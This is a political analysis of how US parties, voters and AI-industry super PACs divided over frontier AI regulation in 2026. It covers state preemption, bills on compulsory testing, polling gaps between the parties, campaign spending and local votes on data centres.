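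Hawley has been more consistent. He proposed licensing in 2023, well before the break-in at Hugging Face, and kept pressing for compulsory evaluation after Trump called the danger a hoax. But his bill with Blumenthal would put a federal department in charge of evaluating a major industry's most important products, which is hard to reconcile with populist conservatives' frequent attacks on federal agencies as unaccountable. He could answer, much as progressives do, that an agency under Congress is easier to correct than a private company.

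Safety advocates defended the states' right to write their own AI rules, even though they usually describe catastrophic risk as a national or global problem, which seems to favour federal rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI reconciled the two positions by saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On this principle, state laws are a substitute for federal action, and its supporters should be willing to give them up for a strong enough federal law.

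People who might otherwise work together disagree even about what "safety" means. Gage notes in *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, that one group uses the word for the risk of extinction and another for bias and discrimination. A bill that both groups call a safety bill might therefore satisfy only one of them.

Progressives mostly ask who has power over AI, and they disagree about whether to believe the companies' warnings. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, treat the alarm as a mass panic and ask why Congress does not use existing laws. They suspect that a coordinated slowdown would amount to a cartel, and that the companies' heavy losses may explain the proposal better than any concern for safety. Like supporters of the market position, they rely on existing law, but they want prosecutors to enforce it far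 more aggressively. Sanders takes the danger seriously enough to propose prison sentences.

In June, Sanders also proposed giving the federal government half of each major AI company, with voting shares and equal representation on its board, so that the public could block harmful decisions and share the profits. But the government would be regulating companies it partly owned. If a safety rule cut their combined value by $100 billion, the government's stake would lose $50 billion, and a future Congress might reject the rule to avoid that loss. Trump, who rejects most regulation, said that month that he would discuss federal stakes with the companies because the public could become "a partner". Both men were drawn to public ownership, but only Sanders wanted to use it to restrain development.

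Some progressives want to slow AI by blocking data centres, partly to gain leverage to win broader rules. Other progressives think data centres are the wrong target. Local officials can block a data centre over issues such as noise or water use without deciding anything about the models inside it, and the company can build elsewhere.

The dealmakers changed their terms most openly. In June, when no bill could pass without Republican leaders' support, Trahan accepted a three-year block on state development laws. Her November revision, written when Democrats were about to take over, left stronger state laws in place. She can fairly say that the June draft differed from the 2025 moratorium, because it offered federal rules in exchange. Still, her June draft would have replaced the frontier laws she now praises as a blueprint, so she seems to have accepted preemption as a concession rather than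 on principle.

### Why party leaders split

Both parties are often inconsistent about states' rights. Many Republicans who want states to decide on abortion or schools wanted Congress to overrule the states on AI, and many Democrats who defend strong federal standards on civil rights and the environment defended state AI laws. The three states with frontier laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so a Republican who votes for preemption is mostly voting to remove Democrats' laws. Both sides could find respectable arguments in federalism for what they already wanted, though the 17 Republican governors had a real interest in keeping their own powers.

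Another explanation is that politicians take cues from their leaders. Members of a president's party learn from his statements which positions are safe and which might bring a primary challenger. This fits Johnson's caution in September fairly well but fits 2025 badly, when a Republican Congress twice refused to pass the preemption that the White House wanted. Trump's influence seems to have been enough to discourage new federal rules but not to make Republicans take power away from their own states.

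Republican leaders also had a simpler means of control, because the Speaker and the majority leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote. A testing bill could therefore fail even if many Republicans supported it. Some did, since the FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors, but we can't infer how many from this, because sponsors look for a partner in the other party whenever a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

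Critics of each side most often attribute its position to donors. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman have paid for a political network that opposes state regulation, and Anthropic has paid for one that supports binding rules. According to Gage, each network has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Spending split this way should deepen divisions within both parties more than it separates them. Trump also promised to cancel Biden's order seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, which counts against the idea that investors bought the Republican position. They may have chosen a candidate who already agreed with them. Sacks's job in the White House then gave that alliance a direct part in policy.

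Nearly everyone mentions competition with China in their speeches, so on its own it is a weak explanation for the divide between the parties. Trump cites it as a reason to go faster, and Amodei as a reason to restrict chip exports. They disagree about whether safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Trahan argues that they would not, because California has had a frontier AI law since January and still hosts many of the world's leading AI companies. Her example shows that a disclosure law did not drive those companies out within a year, but it is little evidence about the effects of licensing or a long pause, which would burden them much more.

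Distrust of the AI companies explains why their warnings did not bring the parties together. Sacks and the progressive critics both suspected a scheme to control competition, but Sacks concluded that the government should do less, while the progressives wanted it to prosecute more. For Hawley and Blumenthal, the same distrust was a reason for government testing. Because distrust crosses party lines, it helps to create factions and alliances but does not predict which party will favour regulation.

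The president's position and his choice of advisers probably explain most of the distance between the parties' leaders, though public statements are weak evidence of private motives. Congress has not fully divided along party lines. Every major frontier bill except the Sanders and Casar ban had a Republican sponsor or negotiator, but Republican leaders never brought one to a final vote. Democrats will control the schedule from January, and Republicans will have to take a public position when compulsory testing first comes to a vote.

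## Voters, money and the 2026 midterms

Voters are less divided over AI than the parties' leaders are. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans think that AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it. They disagree more about slowing AI down, especially if that could help China.

### How far apart voters are

In September 2026, Politico polled just over 2,000 adults about the danger of AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. According to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump's voters thought the chance was at least moderate. Only 26% of respondents thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

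*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. In the poll, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues, so many people who believed the warnings probably chose candidates for other reasons.

Majorities in both parties also think AI is developing too fast and is regulated too little. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in late May. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 76% put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump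 and AI*, 2026).

| View, and when pollsters asked in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (late May) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Safety comes before innovation (mid-September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (September) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Developers should pause AI (September) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
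| AI is developing too quickly (late September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (February–March) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (February–March) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The gaps of 5 and 7 points could be sampling error. The gap is by far the widest when the question names politicians, but even then it is smaller than the 75- or 76-point gaps the Annenberg survey found on immigration, inflation and the economy.

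Neither party had much of an advantage on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% Republicans, and 39% neither. A New York Times/Siena poll earlier in September gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

### Support for an agency and for testing

In July, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published a survey of politically competitive states and districts. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* that voters there overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency to regulate AI and a government-designed safety test. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) found that in nearly all of these places, each proposal had the support of two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans.

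The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was given to 2,000 people in Iowa in May and June and 2,509 people nationwide in February. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which may represent the public less well than a random sample. All of the interviews took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the result.

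These voters may not have had frontier models in mind. The year before, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked 1,202 adults about a government test for AI that makes decisions about matters such as hiring, banking and welfare. Someone could want the government to check a hiring program for discrimination without having a view on whether a model might escape its developer's control.

Other polls found similar views. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. "Safety standards" sound attractive when nobody mentions their drawbacks, so these figures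 are better evidence that voters oppose leaving AI alone than that they support any particular bill.

### When the question mentions China

Mentioning China weakens support for restraint, but the effect depends on what voters would have to give up. In the September Politico poll, 48% of respondents thought AI was now advanced enough that development should pause, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to care about keeping the lead.

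People seem more willing to risk the American lead over China for stricter AI rules than for a slowdown. In April, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them. This fits the Politico result, because a voter can want companies to test their models without wanting them to build the next one more slowly.

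Pollsters can also ask about caution without mentioning its possible downsides. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not mention losing the lead. The industry group TechNet asked about that worry in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), and 69% of 1,978 registered voters said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning. Many people could both prefer a careful approach and be concerned about adversaries winning.

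America's New Majority Project came closer to measuring the effect in 2024. It found that 66% of Americans wanted to limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. The prospect of China taking the lead weakened that support, but still only a minority favored rapid development. Comparing different questions from different polls shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. A better test would ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention China to only one half.

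Competition with China also ranks fairly low when people judge several goals separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China. Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did.

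### Whether leaders move voters

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands. Experiments on other issues show that cues can change people's opinions. Because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several policies, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could tell some respondents about a liberal statement of his and others about a conservative one in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to move towards whichever position they heard.

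Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested 4,531 American partisans on 24 policy issues, giving them persuasive messages, the opposing position of their own party's leader, or both. The leader's position often had more influence than the message, but partisans who knew that position still responded to the message about as much as those who didn't. If opinion on AI works the same way, Trump could make Republicans more hostile to regulation, but evidence of danger could still make them more supportive of it.

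The polls on AI give only indirect evidence. In late May, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. Trump called the danger a hoax in a post on September 14, and two weeks later 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. The Democratic figure was 5 points higher than in May. This shift looks like a response to Trump, but the two polls used different samples and wording, and the Annenberg survey had found a 24-point gap between the parties over regulation several months before his post.

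Many Republicans didn't know where Trump stood on AI. In *Trump and AI*, a poll taken just after his post, 42% thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and the rest were unsure. While 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy. Some 73% put safety first themselves, so most Republican voters had not adopted his view by mid-September. They might still do so if Congress votes on compulsory testing and he campaigns against it, because a clear fight between the parties would make his position better known.

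### Who paid for the campaigns

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, the network that opposes state regulation, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

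Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched months later to oppose it. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. However, Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction may also matter less than it appears, because a gift that covers the nonprofit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

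Two newer groups attacked candidates they linked to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage calls the two groups AI populists because they object mainly to who controls AI.

Estimates of total spending differ because some include the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent far more than the AI industry's. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' combined spending at $250 million.

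| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $170 million | Crypto super PACs |
| About $80 million | AI super PACs, by subtraction |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in the tracker that White runs |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs, in a separate tracker as of November 6 |

The remaining difference of about $7 million probably arises because the two trackers include slightly different committees. Of the $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. Supporters of regulation therefore outspent its opponents, although Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

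### How the candidates fared

The networks' most expensive race was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, spending on Bores made up $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democrats wanted regulation.

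Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did the Republicans the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

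A candidate's party predicted the result better than their backers' views on AI did. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI laws. Most of its Republicans lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

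The populist groups appeared to have the best record, since all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election. If each of the nine Republicans had an independent 80% chance of losing without the populists' involvement, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. A national swing makes it even more likely that they would all lose together. Measuring the advertisements' effect would require comparing these candidates with similar Republicans whom nobody targeted.

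Win rates also depend on which races a group enters, so a donor can improve its record by supporting likely winners. White shows that Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Some of the spending had little to do with candidates' views on frontier AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million to help Mike Rogers in the Michigan Senate race, even though Rogers had said in September that AI development must slow down. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed.

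### The votes on data centres

Local voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, siding with it only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win Congress.

The result is not representative of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents have already organised. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Opposition was higher among Democrats, at 57%, but Republicans were also more likely to oppose the centres (38%) than to support them (28%).

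Opposition to a data centre is also weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules, because a resident may object only to the noise or the electricity bills. In the Annenberg survey, only 14% of people expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. And someone who fears superintelligence may welcome a local data centre that pays property taxes.

In an NBC exit poll that combined the two issues, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the spring, only 6% had ranked AI among their top two issues. The exit poll question was broader, because voters could name any number of major factors and someone who cared only about a local data centre could still say yes. Concern may also have grown after the summer's incidents, but the two questions are too different to show by how much.

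Each network has a reason to describe the results in its favour. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several elections and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", so it benefits if politicians believe its advertisements defeated their colleagues.

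Those beliefs could affect legislation even if the advertisements changed few votes. White argues that much of the crypto networks' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that this year's losses have weakened it. Members of Congress who feared Leading the Future now have less reason to follow it when they vote on AI testing, though its remaining $20 million could still matter in a close primary.
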